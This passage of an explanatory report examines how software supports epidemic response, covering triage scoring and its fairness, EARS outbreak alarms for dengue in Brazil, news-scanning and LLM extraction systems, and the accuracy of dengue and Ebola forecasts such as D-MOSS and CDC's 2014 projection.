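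Critics have questioned whether the rules suit South Africa. One concern is that points for existing illness disadvantage people with chronic disease, which poverty makes worse. The rules never mention income, but a man whose diabetes damaged his kidneys because he lived far from a clinic would rank below a man of the same age who had good treatment.

Frailty scores raise the same problem. *Fair allocation of scarce medical resources during COVID-19 pandemic* describes a protocol that uses the Clinical Frailty Scale, on which a higher score means a greater risk of dying in hospital or never returning home. The protocol rules out decisions based on ethnicity, purchasing power, sex or intellectual disability. But the scale counts needing help with shopping or transport as frailty, so a person with a long-standing physical disability could lose priority for a reason unrelated to their chance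 of survival.

The main argument for using a score is that individual judgement can also harm patients. The Eastern Cape audit cites an American task force's warning that such judgement can let prejudice affect decisions about beds, while a published score at least applies the same rule to everyone. However, *Age, Frailty, Resuscitation and Intensive Care*, a review, notes that prognostic scores were not designed for decisions about individuals. A score that correctly predicts 30% mortality for a group may still be a poor guide to which of two similar patients will live. It also does not show how much a patient would benefit from a bed, which requires an estimate of the same patient's chances without one.

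### What should the software maximise?

Even perfect estimates would not settle who should get the bed in the first example. Suppose C is 35 and would live another 40 years after surviving, while A and B are in their seventies and would each live another ten.

| Objective | Who gets the bed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | B | Largest gain in survival |
| Save the most years of life | C | 8 expected years gained, against 4 for B and 1 for A |
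| Give everyone an equal chance | A, B or C | Lottery |
| Help the worst-off first | A | Highest risk of death |

Under a rule of saving the most lives, a young person's life counts the same as an old person's. *Operationalization of critical care triage during a pandemic surge* lists this rule among the principles a country should agree on before its hospitals run out of beds, partly because agreed rules protect triage officers from legal challenge. However, the rule can add to people's existing disadvantages, because illness and poverty lower their chances of survival.

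Counting years of life takes into account that a person who dies at 35 loses more than one who dies at 75. It also favours people with long life expectancies, who are usually richer and healthier, and it requires predictions decades ahead. The Pittsburgh model partly counts years of life by assigning points for life-shortening illness. The South African society adopted this feature with the rest of the model.

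Giving everyone an equal chance requires no predictions, so errors in the data can't bias it. ARMMAN's calls in enrolment order come close to this, since every woman would eventually get her turn. But they had a smaller effect, saving 101 weeks of listening instead of 622, if those estimates are right. ARMMAN and its research partners chose to maximise total listening. By that measure, a week gained by a well-educated woman in good health counts the same as a week gained by a woman at high risk with nobody else to advise her.

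Emergency departments normally treat the patients in greatest danger first, which reflects a widespread belief that these patients have the strongest claim to care. This works well when the others can safely wait, but when there is only one bed, it can mean treating a patient who dies anyway while another dies for lack of treatment.

In Sierra Leone, researchers and officials had to decide whether to favour remote clinics or larger facilities. One of the researchers writes in *Behind the Paper* that field visits changed the team's assumptions, because small clinics were often unreliable or closed and patients travelled to larger ones when they urgently needed care. The agency wanted to prioritise larger facilities, which gained the most. Medicines are more likely to reach patients at a facility that is open. But patients have less reason to visit a small clinic that receives few medicines,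 and people who cannot travel depend on it.

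## How can software detect an outbreak before it is officially reported?

An outbreak usually becomes official only after a sick person goes to a clinic, a clinician suspects the disease, a laboratory confirms it, and a district office reports it to the ministry. Where clinicians and laboratories are scarce, this can take weeks. Detection software looks for earlier signs, such as an unusual number of fevers in clinic records or a local news story about unexplained deaths.

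### How an alarm works

A program finds an unusual count in routine records by comparing it with a baseline, normally the counts from recent weeks. It uses the baseline to calculate the range in which the next count should fall if nothing has changed, and raises an alarm if the actual count is above that range.

The Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) is a widely used family of such methods. In its usual form, the top of the range is:

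alarm limit = baseline mean + z × baseline standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the weekly counts vary. The multiplier z depends on α, the chance of a false alarm that officials will accept in an ordinary week. For example, z is 3.09 when α is 0.001 and 1.64 when α is 0.05.

Suppose that a town's clinics record these numbers of patients with dengue-like illness:

| Weeks | Patients per week |
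|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 4, 6, 5, 7, 3, 5, 6, 4, 5, 7, 4, 4 |
| 13 and 14 | 8, 9 |
| 15 | 11 |

A version called EARS-C2 leaves the two most recent weeks out of the baseline. For week 15 it uses weeks 1 to 12, which have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.28. With α at 0.001, the limit is 5 + 3.09 × 1.28, or just under 9, so the 11 patients in week 15 trigger an alarm.

EARS-C1 uses the 12 weeks immediately before, including the counts of 8 and 9. These raise the mean to 5.6 and the standard deviation to 1.83, so the limit becomes 11.2 and there is no alarm. A slow-growing outbreak can go undetected because its early cases raise the baseline.

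### Dengue alarms in Brazil

Santos-Silva, Florentino and colleagues (2025), in *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks*, applied both versions to records from public clinics in all 5,570 Brazilian municipalities, from October 2022 to March 2024. Clinicians usually code a visit from the patient's symptoms, before any laboratory result. The researchers therefore counted visits coded as Zika, chikungunya or Oropouche fever as well as dengue, because these diseases have similar symptoms.

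They compared the alarms with outbreaks in Brazil's official case reports. An official outbreak began when probable dengue cases over eight weeks reached 100 per 100,000 inhabitants. These are the results for the researchers' preferred setting, EARS-C2 with a 12-week baseline and α at 0.001:

| Inhabitants | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Alarm in the same week or up to four weeks earlier |
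|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50,000 | 75.0% | 36.5% | 55.8% |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | 85.9% | 34.4% | 66.1% |
| Over 100,000 | 90.0% | 38.3% | 67.8% |
| All municipalities | 76.6% | 36.5% | 57.2% |

The sensitivity figures include alarms raised after the official start of an outbreak, which give no early warning. Alarms came before the official start in 48.5% of outbreaks. This figure may be too high, because the timing analysis described in the methods section covers only outbreaks that the system detected. If 48.5% is a share of those, the system gave advance warning of about 37% of all outbreaks. The paper also reports that up to 69.3% of outbreaks were detected "up to four weeks earlier", but this figure comes from a more sensitive setting and includes alarms in the same week as the official start.

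The maximum lead was four weeks because the researchers disregarded alarms raised earlier than that. They also measured the lead to the official start of an outbreak, not to the first reported case. In a town of 50,000, an outbreak officially begins only once clinicians have reported 50 probable cases within eight weeks. When the researchers tripled the threshold to 300 per 100,000, the share of outbreaks with advance warning rose to 68.4%, probably because a higher threshold takes longer to reach. Running EARS on the case reports as well would show how much of the lead comes from the clinic records and how much from using a more sensitive rule.

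Nearly two-thirds of the alarms were false. Chance explains only some of them, since relaxing α from 0.001 to 0.10 lowered the positive predictive value from 36.5% to just 32.9%. Another likely cause is that EARS compares each week only with the few weeks before it, so it can raise an alarm at the start of an ordinary dengue season. Some "false" alarms may also have been real outbreaks of chikungunya, or of dengue that clinicians did not report. Santos-Silva and colleagues cite estimates of 9 to 21 actual dengue cases for every reported one.

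A surveillance officer who responds to each alarm by phoning the clinic can probably tolerate this error rate, but it would be much more costly for one who sends out a mosquito-spraying team. The researchers also counted an alarm as false unless more alarms followed in consecutive weeks, and an officer who waits for those later alarms loses some of the lead time.

Small towns did worse mainly on sensitivity. The researchers attribute this to weaker health services and technology, and suggest that small towns could rely on alarms from the nearest larger town. The formula also handles small counts poorly. If a village has had no patients for 12 weeks, the mean and standard deviation are both zero, so a single patient triggers an alarm at any value of α.

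Other methods do better when they have more data. The improved Farrington algorithm accounts for seasonal variation by using earlier years as its baseline. According to Santos-Silva and colleagues, it had sensitivity and specificity above 70% in a study of malaria in Ethiopia, where only 25% to 40% of EARS alarms were true. But it needs several years of stable records, and the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted Brazil's records. A Mexican dengue system that added weather data had 100% sensitivity and a positive predictive value of 83%, but only 9 of 137 endemic regions had all the data it needed.

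The Brazilian study was retrospective. The researchers extracted the official case reports in March 2025, a year after the study period ended, when late reports had arrived. An official working at the time would have had fewer reports and recognised outbreaks later, which would increase the system's lead, although late clinic records would reduce it. The health ministry has since included the system in its national plan against dengue, so live results could show how much earlier it detects outbreaks in practice.

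### When the signal drifts

A moving baseline has the advantage of adapting when people's behaviour changes. Google Flu Trends shows what can happen otherwise. From 2008, Google estimated the level of flu in the United States a week or two ahead of official figures, using search terms whose popularity had closely followed past counts of visits to doctors. But people also search for flu when they are worried about it. The service underestimated the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, which came in spring instead of winter. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates peaked at about twice the official level, possibly because heavy news coverage led healthy people to search. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

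Later methods use searches to supplement official data. ARGO, a model that Harvard researchers published in 2015, combines search volumes with recent official counts and refits its weights every week using the previous two years of data, so a search term that stops tracking flu soon loses its weight. The method needs fairly reliable official counts, which are least reliable where surveillance is weakest.

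### Scanning news and rumours

Clinic records reveal nothing about people who never reach a clinic, but a local newspaper or radio station may report that several people in a village have died. Software can search for such stories across many countries and languages. WHO's platform for this, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), scans news, social media and, in some countries, local radio. WHO's African region has 47 countries, and 44 of them use it, according to ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026). NDTV's *Can AI Predict The Next Pandemic* describes similar tools, including EPIWATCH and HealthMap, that draw on news and public health bulletins. These systems differ in detail, but the work generally has five steps:

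1. **Collection.** The software gathers new articles and posts that contain disease names or phrases such as "mystery illness".
2. **Translation.** It translates them into a language the analysts read, or uses a classifier that works in several languages. Local names for diseases are a common source of errors.
3. **Classification.** It labels each text with a disease and a place, and discards articles about vaccination campaigns, past epidemics or "election fever".
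4. **De-duplication.** It groups articles about the same event. Otherwise, fifty newspapers that reprint one story could look like fifty clusters of disease.
5. **Human verification.** An analyst reads what remains and asks local health officials whether it is true. They may send someone to investigate and take samples.

The first four steps reduce how much analysts have to read, but only the fifth can establish that there is an outbreak. Like flu searches, news coverage can change even when the amount of disease doesn't. Once a country announces an Ebola outbreak, journalists report fevers that they would have ignored a month earlier. Places without journalists or internet access may produce no stories.

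Even in Europe, official reports of animal disease typically come about two weeks after an outbreak begins, according to Paudyal, Deschinkel and colleagues. To find earlier signs, they used an LLM to classify more than 85,000 news articles from 28 European countries. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) is also preparing Epi+, a multilingual platform that nine pilot countries will start using in 2027, according to its *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026).

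### Language models as readers

LLMs suit this work because they can extract the disease, place and number of cases from ordinary prose. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested them on reports that EIOS collects. Its July 2026 report, *The Digital Health Perspectives*, describes several working prototypes and concludes that LLMs could make surveillance faster and more accurate. It also warns that they can invent facts and are slow to take in new knowledge, a serious weakness when the disease is new. In August, the centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) called the research exploratory. LLMs could bring together scattered information faster than human readers, but the centre considers human oversight essential before anyone uses them in real surveillance.

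*An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (Consoli, Coletti and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the centre's systems. Every day the system collects new reports from WHO's Disease Outbreak News and gives them to three LLMs. Each extracts the disease, country, date, and numbers of cases and deaths, and the system takes a majority vote on each item. If the models return 15, 17 and 15 cases, the system records 15. Before voting on names, it has to recognise that "Middle East respiratory syndrome" and "MERS-CoV" are the same disease. It does this partly with another model, which scores how similar two terms are in meaning from 0 to 1, and it treats terms that score above 0.8 as equivalent.

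Voting works best when the models make different mistakes. If each of three models is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, two or more are wrong only 2.8% of the time. If two of them always make the same errors, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, no better than one model alone. Two of the three LLMs here are small models built on the same base model, Mistral, so they may make the same errors and outvote the third, a Llama model with ten times as many parameters.

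The system also cannot detect an outbreak before WHO does, because it uses only what WHO has already published. It makes past outbreaks easier to search and count. An earlier study by the centre, *Epidemic Information Extraction for Event-Based Surveillance using Large Language Models* (Consoli, Markov and colleagues, 2024), also used ProMED, which circulates reports of outbreaks, some of them unconfirmed. To show that LLMs speed up detection, researchers would need to run them on such reports as they arrive and compare the time of each alert with the time when analysts noticed the same event.

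### From seven days to two

Etien Luc Koua manages epidemic intelligence, the collection and checking of signals from all these sources, for WHO's Africa office. He told ICT&health in an interview that this work had cut the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. Those five days matter for a disease such as Ebola, because each undetected patient can infect relatives and health workers.

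Software probably deserves some of the credit, but Koua also describes many other changes. In the current Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, health workers and communities send alerts by mobile phone to a central platform. More laboratories can test for the virus, and their results go into a shared database, so officials can see new confirmed cases the same day. Across the region, 43 countries report priority diseases every week through a common system. Much of this is software too, but it consists of forms and databases that transmit people's reports faster and don't detect anything themselves.

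Two efforts in Uganda need little software and could shorten detection times even without news scanning. Resolve to Save Lives' *“Epidemic-Ready” healthcare workers in Uganda sound the alarm to end outbreaks faster* describes a programme in which experienced health workers visit nearby clinics every month and teach staff to identify and report suspicious cases. The United States has also supported surveillance in 45 border districts and at 66 points of entry since 2018, according to CDC's *Uganda factsheet*.

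The mix of diseases also affects the average detection time. If officials usually recognise cholera within two days and Ebola within twelve, a year with more cholera outbreaks will have a shorter average even if surveillance hasn't improved. The fairest way to measure EIOS's contribution would be to record, for every outbreak, which source gave the first signal and how many days later the next source gave one. If a clinic phoned the district before EIOS found the story, EIOS saved no time. Without such records, nobody can say how much of the fall from seven days to two is due to EIOS and how much to the rest of the surveillance effort.

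AI can also save time after detection. A WHO Africa official said that a situation report on the Ebola outbreak now takes an hour instead of a full working day, according to Antena 3's *Cum ajută Inteligența Artificială în lupta cu bolile grave*. The example comes from a report by Anthropic, which makes Claude, the model the teams used. Faster reporting frees staff for other work but does not detect the outbreak any sooner.

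### Agreement with village health workers in Uganda

Community health workers see many fevers before a clinic does, so their records could provide an even earlier signal. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a fever-surveillance pilot in four Ugandan districts. In its first phase, the health workers did not see the AI's output. Such a silent trial is a sensible way to begin because the AI cannot influence the workers' judgements or their patients' care. Whitehead reports "very high agreement" between the AI and the workers but gives no percentage or number of cases, and no primary report seems to be available.

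The agreement may be about reading malaria tests rather than detecting outbreaks. Medic, a non-profit that develops software for community health workers, describes a project in Kenya and Uganda to add an AI tool to its software for tracking fevers in children. The tool helps workers read malaria rapid tests, which show a line on a strip if the result is positive. If this is the same project, the pilot mainly tested whether the AI and the workers read the strips the same way.

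Agreement between the workers and the AI doesn't show that either is accurate. Suppose 100 children have malaria and 20 of their tests show only a faint line. If the workers and the AI both miss the same 15 faint lines, they agree on every child but miss 15% of the cases. An AI that caught all 15 would be more accurate but agree with the workers less often. Agreement can also be high by chance when most results are negative. Two readers who each call 90% of tests negative at random will agree 82% of the time. A better study would compare both the workers and the AI with a laboratory test on the same children.

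To detect an outbreak, the system would have to combine results from many villages and raise an alarm at the right time. Even perfect readings would not show that it can do this. A rise in fevers with negative malaria tests would be a particularly useful signal, since it could point to another disease. The pilot's reported result does not measure how often such alarms would be right.

### The cholera signal in Zambia

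*How can AI help stop the next global disease outbreak*, a TechRadar opinion article by the undersecretary of Abu Dhabi's health department, claims that patterns in thousands of consultations in Zambia indicated a coming cholera outbreak "months before confirmed diagnoses appeared". Health workers had entered patients' symptoms in an app made by ThinkMD. ThinkMD had won a competition run by an Abu Dhabi government initiative, so the undersecretary had an interest in presenting its product as a success.

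The article gives no dates, case counts or rule for raising an alarm. A lead of months needs explaining, because cholera usually causes symptoms within five days of infection and can spread through a town in weeks. It may have been circulating for months without a laboratory test to confirm it, in which case the app's records could have been very useful. But many other infections cause diarrhoea, and cases often increase in the rainy season, so anyone who looks back through the records after a cholera outbreak is likely to find an earlier rise that resembles a warning.

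A dated alert sent before the first confirmed case would be much stronger evidence. ThinkMD would also need to show how many similar alerts were not followed by an outbreak, and whether anyone tested the patients whose cases prompted this alert for cholera.

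## How far ahead can outbreaks be forecast, and how accurately?

Brazil's clinic-based alarms go off only after patients have begun to arrive. Hiring temporary nurses, ordering intravenous fluids and organising mosquito control take weeks, so officials want to know about an epidemic before it starts. Dengue forecasts made one to three months ahead are usually more accurate than an average of past seasons, though sometimes only slightly, and they have missed some of the most unusual epidemics. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, forecasts were reliable for a few weeks ahead at most.

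### Three kinds of model

A regression model estimates how future cases have depended on things officials can measure today. For dengue these are usually recent cases, temperature and rainfall, because the mosquitoes that carry the virus breed in standing water and the virus multiplies faster in warm weather. A simple version is:

log(cases in two months) = a + b × log(cases this month) + c × rainfall + d × temperature

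The computer finds the values of a, b, c and d that best fit past records. If c is 0.002 per millimetre, an extra 100 mm of rain multiplies the expected number of cases by e^0.2, an increase of 22%. *Weekly dengue forecasts in Iquitos, Peru; San Juan, Puerto Rico; and Singapore* describes such models as easy to interpret but limited by their assumptions, such as a straight-line relationship between weather and cases.

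Transmission models simulate the spread of infection. They divide the population into people who can catch the disease, people who have it and people who are immune. In the simplest version:

new infections per day = β × S × I / N

S is the number of susceptible people, I the number of infectious people, N the population, and β a measure of how easily the disease spreads. Each infection leaves one fewer susceptible person, so the simulated epidemic eventually slows even if nobody intervenes. Dengue models often track infected mosquitoes as well. The main difficulty is that health services rarely know how many people are immune. In *An ensemble forecast system for tracking dynamics of dengue outbreaks*, researchers ran 300 copies of a transmission model for the Chinese city of Guangzhou, each with different starting values, including a susceptible share of 70% to 90%.

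Machine-learning models search the records for patterns without anyone specifying in advance which factors matter or what form the relationships take. Most return a single number with no indication of its uncertainty, according to OUCRU (2026), Oxford University's clinical research unit in Vietnam. Its own system for Ho Chi Minh City, DART, gives officials a range, such as "400 to 650 cases". Machine-learning models need long records and tend to do badly in conditions that those records don't include.

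### Scoring a probability

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of each outcome, such as a 30% chance of a dengue outbreak in a district in August. One August can't show whether 30% was right, so forecasters have to score many predictions together. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if there was an outbreak and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, so lower is better. Here is an invented example with five districts.

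| District | Forecast | Outbreak? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| B | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| C | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| D | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| E | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The average is 0.062. Someone who knew only that one district in five has an outbreak could forecast 20% everywhere and score 0.16, so this forecaster has added information. The score means little without that comparison, because low scores are easy to get when outbreaks are rare. If only one district in 20 has an outbreak, forecasting 5% everywhere scores 0.048.

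### Why forecasters combine models

An ensemble usually beats most of the models in it because their errors partly cancel. Suppose that a province will have 500 cases next month and three models predict 400, 560 and 650. They are wrong by 100, 60 and 150, but their average of 537 is wrong by only 37. The general rule is:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the models − average squared distance of the models from their own average

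By this measure, the ensemble never does worse than its members do on average, and it improves on that average most when they disagree. It can still do worse than the best member. Averaging doesn't help much if the three models predict 300, 350 and 400 and the true number is higher than all of them.

*Ensemble approaches for short-term dengue fever forecasts* (Wu, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) tested ensemble forecasts of dengue in more than 180 locations, including the provinces of Brazil, Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. No single model was best everywhere, but the ensembles consistently ranked among the top three. The average errors, as a percentage of the true number of cases, were as follows.

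| Months ahead | Best ensemble | Next-best type of model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.5% | 40% |
| 2 | 54.5% | 55% |
| 3 | 62.7% | 64% |

The ensemble's advantage in average error is tiny, but it is useful because officials don't have to guess which model will work best in a particular province. The errors are large. If 1,000 people fall ill, a typical forecast made three months earlier would be wrong by about 630.

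Those tests used complete historical records, but in 2022 and 2023 the team also made forecasts in real time, when recent case counts were incomplete. An ensemble that gave more weight to recently accurate models ranked in the top three of seven methods 3,318 times. The next best method, a regression that also uses cases in other provinces, did so 2,989 times. These rankings only compare the methods with each other and don't show whether a forecast was accurate enough to act on.

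Accuracy also depends on the time of year. *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics* (2019) compared forecasts from 16 teams for eight years of dengue in Peru and Puerto Rico. The forecasts were good late in the season and poor near its start, when officials have the most time to prepare.

### D-MOSS: six months ahead in Vietnam

Vietnam has used a dengue forecasting system called D-MOSS since June 2019. Every month it combines several models to forecast cases for the next six months in each of the 63 provinces the country had at the time. Its inputs include past cases, satellite data and 42 versions of a seasonal climate forecast from the UK Met Office. Because it uses climate forecasts, it can predict cases further ahead than a system that is triggered by heavy rain.

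*Performance evaluation of an operational dengue forecasting system (D-MOSS) in Vietnam* (Campbell, Colón-González and colleagues, 2026) compared D-MOSS's real-time forecasts with observed dengue cases from July 2019 to September 2022. It also compared the system with a seasonal average, which predicts next October's cases from the average of all previous Octobers. The table gives errors in cases per 100,000 people, with large misses weighted more heavily, and the average error in predicting the peak month.

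| Months ahead | Case error, D-MOSS | Case error, seasonal average | Peak error, D-MOSS | Peak error, seasonal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 | 23.9 | 2.1 months | 2.4 months |
| 3 | 28.0 | 32.6 | 2.4 months | 3.9 months |
| 6 | 26.0 | 35.4 | 3.1 months | 5.8 months |

D-MOSS's case error was 18% lower across all lead times. Campbell and colleagues cite its large advantage at four to six months as evidence that seasonal climate forecasts help.

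The seasonal average's error should hardly depend on the lead time, because an average of past Octobers is the same whether someone calculates it in April or September. In these results, however, its case error rises by nearly half as the lead time grows. At five and six months, it even predicts the peak less accurately than numbers drawn at random from each province's records. The researchers may have matched the averages to the wrong months, or they may have graded each lead time on a different set of months. Until someone explains the pattern, the one-month comparison is probably the safest. At that lead time, D-MOSS's case error was 15% lower than the seasonal average's. An earlier test on historical data, which Campbell and colleagues cite, found that forecasts four to six months ahead were less accurate than a baseline.

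They also asked whether forecasts issued in April 2020 would have helped officials with four decisions about June to October. An "outbreak" meant that cases exceeded the recent average for the month by more than two standard deviations. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the accuracy of always answering no.

| Decision | Question | Times the answer was yes | Accuracy of always saying no |
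|---|---|---|---|
| Budgeting | Will the province have more outbreak months than usual? | 8 of 63 | 87% |
| Response to wet weather | Will the province have an outbreak this month? | 18 of 285 | 94% |
| Response to rising cases | Will the province have an outbreak this month? | 9 of 50 | 82% |
| Managing an outbreak | Is this the peak month? | 8 of 40 | 80% |

D-MOSS's accuracy peaked at between 0.83 and 0.94 across the four decisions, but always predicting no outbreak would have scored between 0.80 and 0.94. The peaks came at high alert thresholds, from 71% to 98%, where the system rarely predicts an outbreak. Campbell and colleagues say the rarity of outbreaks probably explains this, so they also report other measures.

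With the alert threshold at 50%, D-MOSS caught between 63% and 78% of the events, but only 17% to 41% of its alarms were correct. Its Brier scores (lower is better) ranged from 0.16 to 0.38. Giving every case the average probability for that decision would have scored between 0.06 and 0.16, better than D-MOSS on all four decisions. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since nobody knew in April how common outbreaks would be that year. D-MOSS was fairly good at telling higher risks from lower ones for the two decisions about wet weather and rising cases, with AUCs above 0.8, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

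COVID-19 may be partly responsible for the false alarms. Campbell and colleagues cite an estimate that movement restrictions cut dengue in Vietnam by 34% between April and December 2020, which would have turned some correct warnings into false alarms. The false alarms for the first two decisions clustered in the southern provinces, where dengue is common every year. The misses included Son La in the north-west and Kon Tum in the central highlands, both for more than one decision. Waiting for the May forecast improved the ranking slightly but produced more false alarms for the two decisions about wet weather and rising cases.

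The biggest failure came in June 2022, when Vietnam recorded 63,220 dengue cases, the most in any month of the study. Dengue normally peaks there in September or October. That year it peaked in June in 31 provinces, and D-MOSS predicted only one of those peaks, a month ahead. Two years of COVID-19 restrictions had probably left more people without recent immunity, and a different type of the dengue virus had become dominant in some areas. D-MOSS has no data on immunity or virus type, and adding more models without those data would not have filled the gap.

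### Brazil's record season

Brazil's 2024 dengue epidemic was the country's largest. *Forecasting and Early Warning Systems for Dengue Outbreaks* (2026) puts the toll at 4,000 deaths and more than six million probable cases. The government's worst-case estimate was about 4.2 million cases. The count had already passed 2.6 million by early April, according to The Brazilian Report's *Dengue deaths top 1000 mark in Brazil* (2024).

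Fiocruz's *Forecast of dengue cases in 2025* describes a forecasting contest that two Brazilian projects, Infodengue and Mosqlimate, launched in June 2024. Six international teams received the same case and climate data and forecast the 2024 and 2025 seasons in five states. *Leveraging probabilistic forecasts for dengue preparedness and control* reports that no model was consistently best, especially in the unusual conditions of 2024. The organisers combined the models into an ensemble, which Brazil's health authorities adopted for planning. The 2024 epidemic had peaked before the contest began, so the forecasts for that season only tested the models on past data.

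The Barcelona Supercomputing Center reports in *New models improve dengue forecasting in Brazil amid unprecedented outbreaks* that its own entry, which used temperature, rainfall and drought, was among those that did well on 2024. This is plausible, since a model based only on the usual seasonal pattern cannot anticipate an unusual season. Weather data had also helped in 2014, a less extreme year. Three months before that year's World Cup, researchers issued forecasts for Brazil that correctly identified 57% of the areas that went on to have high dengue risk, while seasonal averages identified 33%, according to *Evaluating probabilistic dengue risk forecasts from a prototype early warning system*.

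The teams' models predicted a smaller epidemic in 2025 than in 2024, though possibly a larger one in the south. Nationally, the direction seems to have been right, since a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about whether cases would increase in the first quarter of 2025 resolved as "no". But this was a fairly easy prediction, because a record epidemic is usually followed by a smaller one. The contest has since grown, with 15 teams submitting 19 models in 2025, according to Coelho (2025), in *Infodengue-Mosqlimate Challenge 2025*, and the organisers planned another round for 2026.

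*A statistical model for forecasting probabilistic epidemic bands for dengue cases* presents a separate Brazilian model that forecasts dengue cases a year ahead for 118 health districts, using only past cases. For the 2024–2025 season, the model gave a 50% chance of no more than 1.5 million cases nationally, a 75% chance of no more than 2.2 million and a 90% chance of no more than 3.8 million. A ministry that wants enough supplies for three seasons out of four would order for 2.2 million cases.

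The limits for the previous season were much lower, so the record epidemic must have gone far past the 90% limit. Even with a well-calibrated model, one season in ten should exceed that limit, so a single miss is weak evidence against the model. But the limits rose mainly because the researchers added the record season to the data, too late for anyone planning for 2024.

### Ebola in 2014: a forecast of 1.4 million

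Dengue forecasters have records of many past seasons, but when Ebola reached the cities of West Africa in 2014, nobody had data on a comparable epidemic. In September, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published projections for Liberia and Sierra Leone, based on data to late August. It estimated that the two countries would report 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed. CDC also assumed 2.5 actual cases for every reported one, which gave the widely quoted figure of 1.4 million.

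By that date, the two countries had reported about 19,000 cases, so the projection of 550,000 was about 29 times too high. Critics often compare 1.4 million with the roughly 28,600 cases reported in the whole epidemic, including Guinea. That comparison is less fair because only the 1.4 million includes unreported cases.

Most of the gap comes from assuming that the epidemic would keep growing at the same rate. CDC's corrected estimate for 30 September was 21,000 cases. To reach 1.4 million by 20 January, cases had to double about every 18.5 days for 16 weeks. Over that period, a small change in the growth rate greatly changes the projected total.

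| Time for cases to double | Cases by 20 January |
|---|---|
| 18.5 days | 1.4 million |
| 25 days | 470,000 |
| 40 days | 150,000 |

CDC presented 1.4 million as what might happen without more help, not as its best guess, and foreign governments did send more help. The same report estimated that the epidemic would almost be over by 20 January if, by late December, about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings where they were unlikely to infect anyone.

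When officials act on a forecast, the outcome alone can't show whether the forecast was accurate. If they hear a forecast of 500 dengue cases, spray for mosquitoes, and then see 200, the forecast may have been 300 too high, the spraying may have prevented 300 cases, or each may explain part of the difference.

This doesn't excuse every forecasting error, though. One check is to compare the forecast with case counts from the first few weeks, before the response could have had much effect. CDC's model projected about 8,000 reported cases in the two countries by 30 September, and the actual count was roughly 6,000. Another check is whether cases fell before the response was in place. New cases in Liberia began to fall before most of the treatment units built by the US military had opened, partly because frightened families changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. The projection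 had assumed no such change, so at least part of the gap between projected and actual cases was the model's error.

Later comparisons of Ebola models support much shorter horizons. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine evaluated the forecasts they had made during the epidemic for the area around Freetown, Sierra Leone's capital. The forecasts were well calibrated one or two weeks ahead, but calibration deteriorated after that. A US National Institutes of Health programme ran a contest in which eight models forecast simulated Ebola outbreaks. An ensemble of all eight predicted weekly cases better than any single model, and complicated models did no better than simple ones. The best short-term forecasts came from models with few parameters, fitted only to data from recent weeks.

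Smaller outbreaks are also hard to forecast, because one infected traveller or one unsafe funeral can increase the total several-fold, so forecasts need very wide ranges. Uganda's Ebola outbreak in early 2025 ended with 14 cases, and the one in Kasai province in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) later that year ended with 64. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of forecasts with outcomes for either outbreak, or for the one now under way in the DRC.

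### From a probability to a decision

Suppose that it costs a district US$20,000 to respond to a dengue warning, and that the response would avert a loss of US$100,000 if an outbreak was really coming. If p is the probability of an outbreak, the expected saving is p × 100,000. Responding is worthwhile when that exceeds 20,000:

p > 20,000 / 100,000 = 0.2

Suppose that 100 districts each have a 25% chance of an outbreak. If all of them respond, they spend US$2 million. About 25 outbreaks would have occurred, so the responses avert losses of US$2.5 million. The districts save a net US$500,000, although about 75 of the 100 alarms were false. The triage formula gives the same threshold, because a missed outbreak costs a net US$80,000, four times as much as a false alarm.

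The threshold depends on how well the response works. If spraying prevents only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 40%. If 30 districts are above the threshold but the ministry can afford only ten responses, it must also choose the ten districts where they would do the most good.

It also needs calibrated probabilities, which D-MOSS did not provide in 2020. For the least reliable of the four decisions, only 17% of its alarms at 50% or above were true. At the costs in this example, responding to each of those alarms would have cost US$20,000 and averted an average of US$17,000 in losses, so an official who trusted the stated probabilities would have lost money. For the most reliable decision, 41% of the alarms were true, and responding would have saved far more than it cost. Officials should therefore check how often past warnings of "50%" came true and use that frequency instead,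 although one pandemic year is a poor basis for the correction.

Some harms of false alarms are hard to include in the formula. Residents who have moved their furniture for three needless sprayings may refuse a fourth, and mosquitoes can become resistant to an insecticide that teams use too often.

### Has a forecast reduced illness?

Forecasts can influence officials' decisions, but none of the dengue evaluations above measured whether this improved people's health. Vietnam added D-MOSS to its national dengue guidelines in November 2020, but Campbell and colleagues note that nobody systematically records how local officials use it. By their informal account, officials mostly react to the next month's forecast and make little use of the forecasts for up to six months ahead. In Brazil, local health departments can respond to Infodengue's warnings by treating breeding sites or moving staff.

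At a workshop on DART in May 2026, Phạm Quang Thái of Vietnam's National Institute of Hygiene and Epidemiology said that public health managers were enthusiastic about models at first but had become cautious, OUCRU reports. He argued that managers want to know where to look and what to do next, while modellers get caught up in numbers and technique. He also asked for clearer evidence of practical benefit.

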